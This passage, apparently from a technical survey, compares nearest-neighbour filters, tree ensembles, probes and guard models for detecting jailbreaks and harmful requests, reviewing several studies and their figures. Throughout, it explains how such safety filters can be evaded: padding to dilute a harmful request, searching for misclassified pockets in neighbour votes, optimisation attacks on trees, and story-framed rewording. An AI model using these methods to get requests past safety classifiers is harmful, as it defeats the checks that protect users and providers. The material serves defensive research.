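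The proof assumes that new requests come from the same distribution as the stored ones. If a second school joins and its pupils dictate their messages, storing more typed messages from the first school may never provide a close neighbour for a dictated one. A policy change also breaks the argument, because even a very close neighbour may have an outdated label. The bound is an average over requests, and an adversary can search for requests that the rule misclassifies. Even without any shift, the bound doesn't establish how many examples are enough, because, as Wang and colleagues point out, no rate of improvement holds for every distribution.

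### Distances in many dimensions

Embeddings typically have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and in that many dimensions the distances between random points are nearly equal, which is called distance concentration. The cosine similarity of two random directions in d dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, or 0.71 in two dimensions and 0.03 in 1,024.

Among 13,811 random directions in 1,024 dimensions, the closest to a new random direction typically has a cosine similarity to it of about 0.12. Its distance is 1.32, compared with 1.41 for an average direction, so the nearest neighbour is only about 6% closer than average, which is too little to call it similar in any useful sense. In two dimensions, the same number of directions would be a few hundredths of a degree apart, so any new direction would have a very close neighbour.

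Embeddings of related texts are much closer together than random vectors would be, but the useful range of similarities can still be narrow. In *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (Alanova, Minko and colleagues, 2026), a filter using the embedding model multilingual-e5-large flagged 95% of harmless Chinese prompts at a similarity threshold of 0.82. At 0.88 it flagged none of them, but caught just 7% of the harmful ones. Random concentration alone can't explain this, since these similarities are far from 0. The model probably gives all texts embeddings that point in roughly the same direction, which also keeps their similarities within a narrow range.

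### How filters do on new sources

Alanova and colleagues tested whether a filter that stores only English prompts can catch attacks in other languages. They started with 15,237 unsafe prompts from the training split of the Jayavibhav dataset, removed duplicates and malformed entries, and kept the prompts that at least one of two guard models classified as unsafe. This left a "codebook" of 13,811 prompts. They computed the vectors with BGE-M3, a multilingual embedding model. They tested the filter on prompts from Jayavibhav and three other datasets, in English and in machine translations into Russian, Chinese and Arabic.

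| Test prompts | AUC, English | AUC, translated | Detection at 1% false positives, English | Detection, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 0.83 | 0.77–0.81 | 25.6% | 20.1–22.8% |
| SafeGuard | 0.99 | 0.98–0.99 | 91.9% | 78.5–87.7% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.72 | 0.66–0.70 | 23.0% | 14.0–21.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.62 | 0.60–0.63 | 3.3% | 4.5–6.4% |

Translating prompts reduces the filter's detection rate much less than changing their content does. The filter catches most SafeGuard attacks in all four languages, but it catches at most 6.4% of Aegis 2.0, NVIDIA's varied collection of unsafe prompts, in any of them. All the foreign-language prompts are translations from English, so the test is only weak evidence of how well the filter catches attacks originally written in Arabic or Chinese.

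The paper also gives a second, lower set of AUCs for some of these tests, including 0.854 for one of the Russian translations of SafeGuard. That figure can't be right for the same run, because the filter caught 93.1% of those prompts at a false positive rate of 4.6%, which requires an AUC of at least 0.88.

The results depend only partly on how closely the test prompts resemble the stored ones. SafeGuard's attacks are fairly uniform and, like the codebook's, often follow standard jailbreak templates. Alanova and colleagues don't report how many have near-copies in the codebook, so the 91.9% may largely measure how well the filter recognises variants of stored prompts. Detection is poor on the Jayavibhav test prompts, even though they come from the same source as the codebook and ought to be the easiest. This is because the harmless prompts also resemble the stored ones, and the filter has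 no harmless examples that could outweigh a match. In a test of codebook size, the filter caught 98.1% of harmful English prompts from Jayavibhav but also flagged 80.1% of the harmless ones.

Adding examples to a filter's codebook can raise a request's highest similarity to any example but never lower it, so at a fixed threshold a larger codebook catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones. On English JailbreakBench prompts, using the whole codebook instead of a quarter of it raised detection from 62% to 80% and false positives from 28% to 55%.

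As with Fomin's probes, no single threshold suits every source. Limiting false positives to 1% required a threshold of 0.68 on English SafeGuard prompts and about 0.81 on JailbreakBench and Aegis. The paper's most impressive figure, a 96.2% cut in successful jailbreaks on Jayavibhav, must come from a much looser setting. In one of the runs behind that figure, five attacks succeeded, which was 62.5% of the unsafe prompts that got past the filter, so only eight of the 500 got past. A filter that detects about a fifth of unsafe prompts would have let through around 400. The study tests no other detector, so it can't show whether a trained classifier would do better with the same embeddings.

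An earlier system shows how much performance depends on having examples from the right source. In *Class-RAG*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) built a classifier at Meta that finds the two nearest harmful and two nearest harmless examples and gives them to a fine-tuned language model, which decides whether the prompt is harmful. They trained it on one collection of image-generator prompts and tested it on another, I2P++. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

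| Classifier | Score on I2P++ |
|---|---|
| Small four-layer classifier, no stored examples | 0.361 |
| Fine-tuned language model, no stored examples | 0.165 |
| Class-RAG, examples from the training collection | 0.229 |
| Class-RAG, 1,691 examples added from I2P++ and one other test collection | 0.791 |

Looking up examples from the old source helped a little, but the small classifier still did better. The gain was large only when the stored examples included prompts from I2P++. These differed from the test prompts, but I2P++ was no longer an unseen source.

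### How votes do

*SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) describes a vote that uses a language model's activations instead of a separate embedding. Its reference set has about 45,000 harmless and 20,000 harmful inputs, both text and images. For each new input, the detector finds the k stored activations nearest to the last token's activations at each of several layers, then averages the share of harmful neighbours across layers. With k = 3 and three layers, an input with three, two and one harmful neighbours would have shares of 1, 0.67 and 0.33, which average 0.67. The detector would flag this input at the threshold of 0.61 used for text on Gemma-3-4B.

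The developers set the thresholds so that the detector flagged at most 0.1% of harmless validation inputs. On the test data, the share of harmless text inputs it flagged rose to 6.0% on Gemma and 0.5% on Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model. For images, the share was 0% on Gemma and 10.7% on Phi-3.5. The table gives the share of attacks that the detector missed.

| Test attacks | Source also in the reference set? | Missed, Gemma | Missed, Phi |
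|---|---|---|---|
| Text injections, yes-or-no questions | Yes | 17% | 20% |
| Text injections, general instructions | Yes | 13% | 44% |
| Text injections, hotel reviews | Yes | 45% | 32% |
| StrongREJECT, text | No | 20% | 39% |
| FigStep, images | No | 24% | 0% |
| VPI-Bench, images | No | 1% | 0% |
| Astra, images | No | 100% | 0% |

The detector missed many of the text injections, even though they came from the same collection as half of the harmful reference examples (the individual prompts differed). It did best on images from new sources, except that on Gemma it missed all 140 Astra attacks. Some of its success on images may come from detecting typed text rather than harm, because the Astra attacks are pictures of typed text, while the harmless test images all come from collections of questions about pictures.

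The baseline most similar to SALLIE is RCS-KCD, which transforms the activations with a trained network, then compares the distance to the 40th nearest harmless example with the distance to the 40th nearest harmful one. On Phi it had a higher F1 than SALLIE, 0.91 against 0.87, but wrongly flagged 32% of harmless texts. GPT-4.1 mini, prompted as a judge, had an F1 of 0.98 on text, compared with SALLIE's 0.79 on Phi and 0.85 on Gemma, but on images it missed about a quarter of the attacks. Azov and colleagues also tried a linear classifier, which flagged every harmless input, but they used a different language model and much less training data for it, so the result is weak evidence on whether nearest-neighbour votes work better than linear rules.

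Bates and Gurevych made a fairer comparison of that kind in *Like a Good Nearest Neighbor* (2023). They fine-tuned an embedding model, then classified the same embeddings with either a vote among the three nearest neighbours or logistic regression. The table shows average precision, which is nearly the same measure as in the Class-RAG test but on a scale from 0 to 100. Each figure averages ten runs with 100 to 1,000 training examples.

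| Task | Examples per class | Vote | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insincere questions on the website Quora | Balanced | 29.5 | 52.8 |
| Insincere questions on the website Quora | Very unbalanced | 14.4 | 31.8 |
| Counterfactual statements in product reviews | Balanced | 56.8 | 78.6 |
| Counterfactual statements in product reviews | Very unbalanced | 15.6 | 34.5 |

Logistic regression performs much better than the nearest-neighbour vote. With k = 3, however, the vote has only four possible scores, so many requests tie, and average precision penalises ties. A larger k, or a score that used distances, might have narrowed the gap. The test also did not measure how the two rules compare on unseen sources, because its data came from the same sources as the training data.

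Bates and Gurevych's method, LaGoNN, appends the nearest training example's label and distance to the request, embeds the extended text and passes the embedding to logistic regression. With balanced classes, this raised the scores slightly on both tasks, from 52.8 to 53.4 and from 78.6 to 79.8. With very unbalanced classes, it raised the score on the first task from 31.8 to 38.4 but lowered it on the second from 34.5 to 30.9.

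### Decisions that point to an example

When a similarity filter flags a request, the only explanation is the stored example it matched and the similarity score. A reviewer who sees that "I need eight hundred words about the Danish prince" matched "Write my essay on Hamlet" can judge at once whether the match makes sense, but can't tell from it which aspects of the two texts the embedding model treated as similar. When the filter passes a request, the only explanation is that no stored example was similar enough.

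Verdicts based on votes are harder to explain. On Gemma, SALLIE's verdict on a text depends on 51 neighbours, three at each of 17 layers. Chen and colleagues trained Class-RAG's language model to cite the examples it relied on, but to save time in use they cut its output to a single token, which leaves no room for a citation.

Developers can also update the stored examples quickly. Once they add a new attack's embedding, the filter can flag close variants of it. Chen and colleagues estimate that updating their system takes minutes to hours, while retraining takes days to weeks. However, one example may not be enough when the filter decides by majority vote. If k = 5 and the four other neighbours of a new attack are harmless, the attack still passes, and the developer has to add at least two more examples like it.

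Storing and searching the examples takes memory and time. SALLIE's reference sets for Gemma occupy 10.7 gigabytes. Searching them took 43 milliseconds for text and about a second for images. The developers had compressed the text activations from 2,560 numbers per layer to 64, but had not compressed the image activations. A compressed version for images was almost as accurate and took less than 50 milliseconds.

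### Diluting a harmful request

A single embedding has to represent the whole request, so unrelated text can draw it away from the stored examples. In an idealised model, a harmful meaning and a harmless one are vectors of length 1 at right angles, and the request's embedding mixes them in shares a and 1 − a. Its cosine similarity to the harmful meaning is then

a / √(a² + (1 − a)²).

| Harmful share of the request | Cosine similarity to the harmful meaning |
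|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.71 |
| 25% | 0.32 |
| 10% | 0.11 |

At a threshold of 0.66, which Alanova and colleagues proposed for use in every language, the filter would miss a request if less than about 47% of it was harmful. Real embedding models don't simply average meanings, and unrelated texts rarely have a similarity of 0, so these figures show only the direction of the effect.

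SALLIE uses the last token's activations partly because earlier work found that averaging over all tokens can drown out a signal carried by a few of them. Its own comparison doesn't clearly support this. On text, averaging reduced the share of missed attacks on Gemma from 23% to 12% but raised the false positive rate from 6% to 86%. On images, averaging caught about three quarters of the Astra attacks that the last-token version missed completely.

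A defender can divide a request into passages, compute an embedding for each and flag the request if any passage is too similar to a stored example. Padding in other passages then has no effect. But every passage is another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless passage has an independent 1% chance of being flagged, a harmless document of 20 passages has a chance of

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%.

To keep the rate for such documents at 1%, the developer would have to lower the rate per passage to about 0.05%, and the stricter threshold would miss more attacks. Passages from one document tend to be alike, so the real increase is probably smaller than 18-fold.

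Comparing each passage separately also removes its context. If a teacher pastes in the school's list of forbidden requests and asks for a clearer version, the filter can wrongly flag the line "Write my essay on Hamlet" because it perfectly matches a stored example. The filter can also miss a request that is harmful only when two of its passages are read together. Using overlapping passages and scoring the whole text as well would catch some of these requests, but would also create still more chances for a false alarm.

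### Why a single neighbour is fragile

The main theoretical result on evading nearest-neighbour votes concerns regions where labels overlap, so that requests with nearly the same features are sometimes harmful and sometimes not. Wang and colleagues proved that if k stays fixed, the safe radius at a point in such a region shrinks to zero as the collection grows, provided the data are spread smoothly around that point.

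If 90% of the examples in a region are harmful and 10% are harmless, a filter with k = 1 passes a small pocket of requests around each harmless example. More data creates more pockets, closer together, so an adversary can reach one with a smaller and smaller change to a request. The average error rate hardly changes, so accuracy tests don't reveal the problem.

A larger k makes the pockets rarer, since several harmless examples have to be close together to win the vote. If the labels of the k neighbours are independent, the filter passes a request at a given point in this region with the following probability.

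| k | Chance that most neighbours are harmless |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% |
| 11 | 0.03% |

For any fixed k, though, a large enough collection will have such a cluster somewhere near the request. Wang and colleagues showed that votes become as robust as the best possible rule if k grows at least as fast as √(d n log n), where n is the number of examples and d the number of dimensions. They don't know whether k has to grow that fast, and they consider such values too large to use. Ignoring a constant factor, the formula gives a k of about 6,800 for SALLIE's roughly 65,000 examples and 64 dimensions, whereas SALLIE uses a k between 3 and 11. A k that large would also defeat the purpose of storing new attacks, because a hundred examples of a new kind of harm could never form a majority of 6,800 neighbours.

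Their alternative keeps k = 1 and prunes the collection until no two examples with different labels are within a distance r of each other:

1. Give each example a provisional label from the majority of a large group of its neighbours, or none if the majority is too narrow.
2. Mark an example as reliable if its own label agrees with its provisional one and every example within distance r has that same provisional label.
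3. Keep all the reliable examples and as many of the others as possible without leaving two oppositely labelled examples within r of each other.
4. Give each new request the label of its nearest remaining example.

After pruning, a request that starts at a stored example's position keeps its verdict if it moves within a distance of r/2. In the six-example illustration, the harmful example at (3, 1) has a safe radius of 1.41 when k = 1. Adding a harmless example at (3.5, 1) would reduce the radius to 0.25, and pruning that example would restore it to 1.41. Wang and colleagues guarantee an improvement only for very large collections, but in their experiments on three datasets, the pruned version roughly matched or exceeded the robustness of both an ordinary single-neighbour vote and one trained on altered examples.

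Pruning suits data in which close neighbours with different labels are mostly noise, but with requests the different labels are often correct. For example, "Write my essay on Hamlet" and "Mark my essay on Hamlet" are close together and correctly have different labels, yet pruning could remove one of them. The vote would then give both requests the same label.

### Mislabelled examples

Wrong labels affect the two algorithms differently. If someone stores "Mark my essay on Hamlet" as harmful, a similarity filter flags that request and everything close to it, however many correctly labelled harmless examples are stored. In a vote with k = 1, the mistake affects only requests that are closer to this example than to any other. With k = 3, it changes the result only if at least one other neighbour is also labelled harmful.

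A filter with many examples can tolerate few such mistakes. If no two of the 13,811 examples in the codebook flagged the same harmless request, each could flag, on average, fewer than one harmless request in a million before the total false positive rate reached 1%. A single bad example that matched one harmless request in a thousand would account for a tenth of that 1%. Because every flag can be traced to the example that caused it, a provider can at least count each example's false alarms and delete the examples that cause the most.

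Chen and colleagues reversed every label in Class-RAG's collection and removed the explanations stored with the examples. A classifier that only took a vote among the nearest examples would have reversed all its verdicts. Class-RAG reversed its verdict on 99.5% of the safe prompts but only 12.3% of the unsafe ones. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the safety training of the underlying Llama model, which had apparently learned to recognise unsafe content regardless of how the examples were labelled. In a system like this, a harmless example stored as harmful is therefore likely to cause more errors than a harmful one stored as harmless.

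## Tree ensembles, kernel methods and small neural networks

Tree ensembles, kernel methods and small neural networks can draw boundaries that a linear model can't. On word counts, for example, no linear rule can forbid "write essay" and "correct quiz" while permitting "write quiz" and "correct essay". A tree can do this by testing whether the request contains "write" and then whether it contains "essay". The gain is smaller on embeddings and activations, which already combine words. A more flexible rule can also fail in more ways on requests unlike its training data.

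### Three rules and a distant request

A decision tree puts a request through a series of yes-or-no tests, each comparing one feature with a threshold, until the request reaches a leaf, which holds a number. An ensemble adds up or averages the numbers from many trees. In a random forest, each tree learns from a random sample of the examples and features. In boosted trees, each new tree is trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

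A Gaussian-kernel method lets every training example add to the score or subtract from it, with an influence that fades with distance:

s = b + α₁e^(−γd₁²) + α₂e^(−γd₂²) + … + αₙe^(−γdₙ²).

Here dᵢ is the distance from the request to example i, αᵢ is that example's weight, γ sets how fast the influence fades, and b is the bias.

A small neural network computes several weighted sums of the features, passes each through a function and combines the results using further weights. Most small networks use the ReLU function, max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero.

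Simple versions of all three rules classify the six examples from the earlier illustration correctly:

- Trees: the first adds 1.5 if x₁ is above 2 and subtracts 1.5 otherwise. The second adds 1 if x₂ is below 2 and subtracts 1 otherwise.
- Kernel method: harmful examples have a weight of 1 and harmless ones −1, with γ = 0.5 and b = −0.2.
- Network: the score is max(0, x₁ − 2) − max(0, x₂ − 2).

The table shows their scores and the matching probabilities of harm for a training example, the distant request at (8, 6), and a request ten times as far out.

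| Rule | (3, 1) | (8, 6) | (80, 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | 2.5 (92%) | 0.5 (62%) | 0.5 (62%) |
| Gaussian kernel | 2.0 (88%) | −0.2 (45%) | −0.2 (45%) |
| ReLU network | 1.0 (73%) | 2.0 (88%) | 20 (over 99.99%) |

The trees give both distant requests the same score because no threshold lies between them. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, point out that the thresholds on a feature divide its values into intervals within which the output can't change. The first and last of these intervals extend without limit.

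Far from the data, every term in the kernel method except the bias is almost zero, so the bias determines the result. Here the bias is slightly negative, so the rule passes any unfamiliar request, much as a similarity filter does. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives a formula for how far a request must be from the data for a rule with no bias to give both classes nearly equal probabilities. By that formula, this rule with b = 0 would give any request more than 3.4 away from every example a probability between 49% and 51%.

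The network behaves like a linear model once both features exceed 2, because its score is then x₁ − x₂. Hein and colleagues proved that ReLU networks in general behave similarly, because each divides the feature space into a finite number of regions and is linear within each one. A request that moves outwards in a straight line eventually enters a region that it never leaves, where the score rises or falls at a constant rate. In almost every direction, the confidence therefore approaches 100%, and it can do so for the wrong class. The example network scores a request at (60, 80) at −20 and passes it with near certainty, even if the request is harmful, so a system that sends only uncertain cases to a second classifier would not send this one.

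The theorem applies only to features that can grow without limit, which excludes embeddings scaled to length 1 and pixel brightness. However, Hein and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks gave high-confidence predictions for images unlike any in their training data. They reduced this overconfidence by also training networks to give low-confidence predictions for images of random noise. All their experiments used images, so it is unknown how much of this carries over to harmful requests.

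### Comparisons on text

The fairest way to test the effect of a classifier's flexibility is to train several classifiers on the same features. Foo and Khoo (2024) did this in *LionGuard* for unsafe posts in Singlish, the English creole that many Singaporeans speak. They collected 138,000 forum comments, had three language models label them, and trained three classifiers on the same embeddings: ridge regression (a linear model with a penalty on large weights), boosted trees, and a neural network with one hidden layer. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve.

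| Category | Positive examples | Ridge regression | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unsafe content | 8,375 | 0.819 | 0.816 | 0.792 |
| Toxic | 7,295 | 0.827 | 0.807 | 0.802 |
| Hateful | 537 | 0.480 | 0.455 | 0.375 |
| Violent | 153 | 0.514 | 0.489 | 0.299 |
| Self-harm | 82 | 0.507 | 0.472 | 0.286 |

The linear model matched or beat the other two in every case, even though Foo and Khoo tuned the trees and the network. The network scored slightly lower when it had thousands of positive examples and much lower when it had about a hundred. The embedding mattered much more than the classifier. With embeddings from HateBERT, a model trained on abusive comments, ridge regression scored 0.083, about the same as random guessing. The test comments came from new threads in the same forums, so these results don't show how the three classifiers compare on a new source.

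Galinkin and Sablotny (2025), in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, trained random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and nearest-neighbour rules on four kinds of embedding. In cross-validation, random forests did best on three of the embeddings and a six-layer network did best on the fourth. The two forests they tested further had an F1 of 0.97 in cross-validation but only 0.82 to 0.83 on a separate test set drawn from the same sources. On collections from new sources, the forests' errors varied widely.

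| Test data | Missed, Snowflake embeddings | Wrongly flagged | Missed, NVE5 embeddings | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own test set | 21.9% | 0.9% | 23.8% | 0.9% |
| ToxicChat | 81.3% | 0.2% | 29.7% | 4.6% |
| JailbreakHub | 4.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 14.3% |

Galinkin and Sablotny consider JailbreakHub the most realistic of the three datasets, and they got their best result on it, an F1 of 0.96 with the Snowflake forest. But most of the jailbreaks in the training data came from the same researchers who compiled JailbreakHub, so it is hardly an unseen source. On ToxicChat, the same forest missed four in five jailbreaks. The study did not include a linear model, so it does not show whether the forests' flexibility helped.

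### Why flexibility can help on familiar data and hurt elsewhere

One reason for the small gains is that a linear boundary often fits the training data already. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* found that in safety-trained models, the activations for harmless, harmful and adversarially worded prompts form clusters that a linear boundary can separate. A linear boundary fits so often partly because there are so many features. A linear probe on 4,096 activations can almost always fit 3,000 examples, whatever their labels. For this reason, the paper left out topics with fewer texts than a model has activations. A more flexible classifier can't improve on a perfect fit, so it only changes how texts outside the training set are classified.

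More flexible classifiers can also learn more shortcuts. Suppose the cheating requests from the first school end in a full stop more often than the permitted ones. A tree could learn that "essay" is a sign of cheating only in messages with a full stop, a combination that a linear model on the same features can't represent. This might raise the tree's cross-validation score, but at the second school, where pupils dictate without punctuation, it would miss every request for an essay.

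Both effects appear in Ben-David and colleagues' bound on the error in a new domain. A richer model class can lower λ, the smallest combined error that any one rule achieves on both domains. But it can also detect more differences between the domains, which raises the divergence d. Suppose that, in telling typed messages from dictated ones, the best linear classifier gets 20% of each wrong and a tree ensemble gets 2% of each wrong. The estimated divergence is then 1.2 for linear rules and 1.92 for trees. Even so, in Fomin's tests on held-out datasets, a small network's accuracy was less than two points below a linear probe's.

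### A short harmful passage in a long input

Flexibility is more useful when a classifier must identify which part of a request matters. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training prompts were short, but users can give Gemini about a million tokens at once. In one test, the researchers therefore placed harmful requests before, after or among entire code repositories.

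A linear probe that averages its score over all tokens fails here because padding dilutes the harmful passage, much as it does in a single embedding. Suppose 20 harmful tokens score 4 each and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 50 tokens the average is 1, but in a prompt of 1,000 tokens it is −0.9, so the prompt passes.

An attention probe replaces the plain average with a weighted one and learns which tokens to weight more heavily. If each of the 20 harmful tokens has 150 times the weight of each harmless token, together they have 75% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only 0.3% in a prompt of 900,000.

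Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax probe avoids this dilution. It has several sets of weights, called heads, and adds up each head's highest token score. Padding can't lower a maximum, but every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm, as every extra passage does for a similarity filter. A compromise is to take an attention-weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and use the highest average, so that a single odd token counts for less.

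| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Attacks framed as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Linear, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 14.2% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
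| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 44.8% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% | 20.9% | 38.5% |
| Attention in windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |

Most of the difference between probes on long attacks comes from how they combine tokens. Even a linear probe caught nearly all of these attacks when it used the highest running average, but it also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The window probe, trained without long prompts, caught 97% of long attacks with few false alarms. Training the ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory.

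The two MultiMax rows show that flexibility can help on familiar inputs but hurt on new ones. The version with 20 heads missed fewer short attacks but flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. The size of that increase may be partly due to chance, since MultiMax results vary greatly with the random starting point of training. Similarly, the plain attention probe was among the best designs on ordinary text-classification tasks, where training and test data came from the same source, but missed 88% of long attacks. Its median AUC on the ordinary tasks was 0.98, compared with 0.95 for logistic regression.

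The table probably understates how well linear probes perform. Kramár and colleagues' own linear probe had a median AUC of 0.81 on those ordinary tasks, well below the logistic regression, and they attribute the low score to training settings chosen for larger probes.

None of the designs solves the problem of reworded attacks. For the last column, a language model rewrote each attack as part of a story, and the window probe missed 42.5% of these, compared with 8.6% of short attacks. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

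### Crossing a threshold

An adversary can change a tree ensemble's classification only by moving features across thresholds. The two trees above give the request at (3, 1) a score of 2.5. Raising x₂ past 2 lowers the score to 0.5, and the trees still flag the request. Lowering x₁ to 2 instead gives −0.5, and the request passes. The smallest change that evades detection therefore has length 1, which is also the safe radius.

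Finding that change is harder in a realistic ensemble. With 100 features and ten thresholds on each, there are 11¹⁰⁰ combinations of intervals, far too many to check one by one. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. They still solved it exactly for ordinary ensembles by handing it to an optimisation program:

1. Use a yes-or-no variable for every threshold test and a variable for every leaf.
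2. Require the answers to be consistent: a feature below 2 must also be below 3.
3. Require each tree to end in the one leaf that its answers lead to.
4. Require the leaf values to add up to the opposite verdict.
5. Among all solutions, find the one closest to the original input.

They applied this to classifiers that tell handwritten 2s from 6s. Boosted trees and random forests had error rates of 0.25% or less on ordinary images, compared with 1.5% for linear models. But the tree ensembles were the easiest to evade under all four measures of distance. A Gaussian-kernel method appeared to be the hardest to evade, although the researchers could only search for its weak points approximately. Galinkin and Sablotny, Foo and Khoo, and Kramár and colleagues did not include a kernel method, so their work on text can't confirm this advantage.

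Adding evading images to the training data at every round of boosting made the trees the hardest classifier to evade by changing a few pixels. It also made them easier to evade than before with every other kind of change measured, such as small changes to many pixels.

### Training trees to resist small changes

Trees are brittle partly because ordinary training ignores how close the examples are to a threshold. In the six-example illustration, it rates the splits x₁ > 2 and x₁ > 2.9 equally because both classify every example correctly. But two harmful examples have x₁ = 3, and an adversary who can lower x₁ by 0.5 could move both across the second threshold. In *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) score each possible split by its worst result when examples near the threshold can fall on either side. In one of their illustrations, the usual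 method picks a split that is 80% accurate but drops to 0% after small changes, while theirs picks one that stays 70% accurate.

Training a classifier to withstand worst-case attacks can make it less accurate for the majority of users, who are not trying to evade it. *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2020) introduced Groot, a training method with a setting that controls the balance between accuracy for these users and robustness to attackers.

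*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025) compared such methods on six datasets of numerical and tabular records. The table shows results for two of these datasets. "Under attack" means accuracy when an adversary may change every feature by a small amount fixed for each dataset.

| Method | Fraud: accuracy | Fraud: under attack | Fraud: training time | Income: accuracy | Income: under attack |
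|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 77% | 10% | 0.3 s | 85% | 84% |
| Boosted trees | 76% | 3% | 2.2 s | 81% | 81% |
| Groot forest | 77% | 76% | 2.5 s | 85% | 84% |
| Robust boosting | 78% | 78% | 2,823 s | 85% | 85% |

Groot restored nearly all the accuracy lost on the fraud data and added about two seconds to training. Almost no accuracy had been lost on the income data. Gerlach and colleagues warn that a model can look robust because it predicts the most common class most of the time. Verifying a model's robustness usually takes longer than training it. A Groot forest took 10 to 100 times as long to verify as to train, and verification time grew steeply with the depth and number of trees.

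Robust tree methods assume that an adversary can change each feature separately by at most a known amount, which suits pixels and table columns better than text. If a feature records whether a word is present, replacing that word crosses the feature's threshold wherever the developer sets it. If the features are embeddings, the robustness guarantee may not cover a reworded request, because nothing limits how far rewording can move the features. Other guarantees in feature space have the same gap.

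## Fine-tuned and prompted language models

Linear models, nearest-neighbour filters and tree ensembles learn what is forbidden only from labelled examples. A developer can also give a language model written rules, by putting the policy and the request into one prompt and asking whether the request breaks the policy. When the school bans outlines in September, the developer can in principle add a sentence to the prompt instead of collecting new examples. This works only if the model's verdict depends on the text of the policy, which is only partly true of many guard models.

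### From a token to a score

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To use one as a classifier, a developer asks for a one-token answer and compares the probabilities of the two possible answers. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, use "1" for harmful and "0" for harmless, which gives the score

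P(1) / (P(1) + P(0)).

If the model gives "1" a probability of 0.6, "0" a probability of 0.2 and all other tokens 0.2 together, the score is 0.75.

This is logistic regression in another form. At the end of the prompt the model has computed a vector of activations, h. It multiplies h by a stored vector for each token, here u₁ and u₀, and the probabilities of the two tokens are proportional to e^(u₁·h) and e^(u₀·h). The score is therefore

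1 / (1 + e^(−(u₁ − u₀)·h)),

a linear model on h with weights u₁ − u₀. Unlike an ordinary linear probe on the request, it uses activations that depend on the policy too, and fine-tuning can change how the model computes them.

A developer can set any threshold for this score. Software that returns only the more probable answer fixes the threshold at 0.5. Most of the comparisons below use such verdicts, so some of the misses may come from a threshold that was too high.

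*Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training* (Liu, Baldini and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of presenting a policy. Llama Guard 3 receives all the forbidden categories at once and names those the request violates. Google's ShieldGemma and IBM's Granite Guardian check the request against one category at a time, and it counts as unsafe if they judge that it violates any of them. The second method needs a separate run for each category, and each run adds another chance of a false alarm.

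A smaller kind of language model can score all the categories in one run. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 0.3 billion parameters that processes the category descriptions together with the request. It averaged an F1 of 87.7 on five sets of prompts, compared with 89.4 for the best of six guard models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. These results are weak evidence of how well the model would apply new policies, because the developers tested it themselves on standard benchmarks, one of which comes from the same collection as the training data.

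### Guard models, prompted classifiers and reasoning

Developers usually fine-tune a guard model with the policy in its prompt. A prompted classifier needs no labelled examples, but its results can depend heavily on the prompt's wording, as Fomin found with his prompted judge. It may also give no usable answer. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) left out every general Llama model they tried because each failed to answer their yes-or-no question more than half the time. A provider has to decide whether to block or allow a request when the classifier gives no verdict.

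A reasoning classifier writes an analysis before its verdict. This can help with complicated rules, but Martin and Roger note that the probability of the final token, which would otherwise be a simple score, then no longer reflects the model's confidence, presumably because the token only repeats the conclusion of the analysis. They ask the model for a number from 0 to 100 instead.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of openly available models that OpenAI fine-tuned to reason from any policy the developer supplies. One test gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right under every policy. ToxicChat, the other test in the table, consists of real users' messages to a chatbot.

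| Model | Right under every policy | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal to OpenAI) | 52.2% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking (general model) | 43.2% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b (before fine-tuning) | 32.5% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b (before fine-tuning) | 32.1% | 75.9% |

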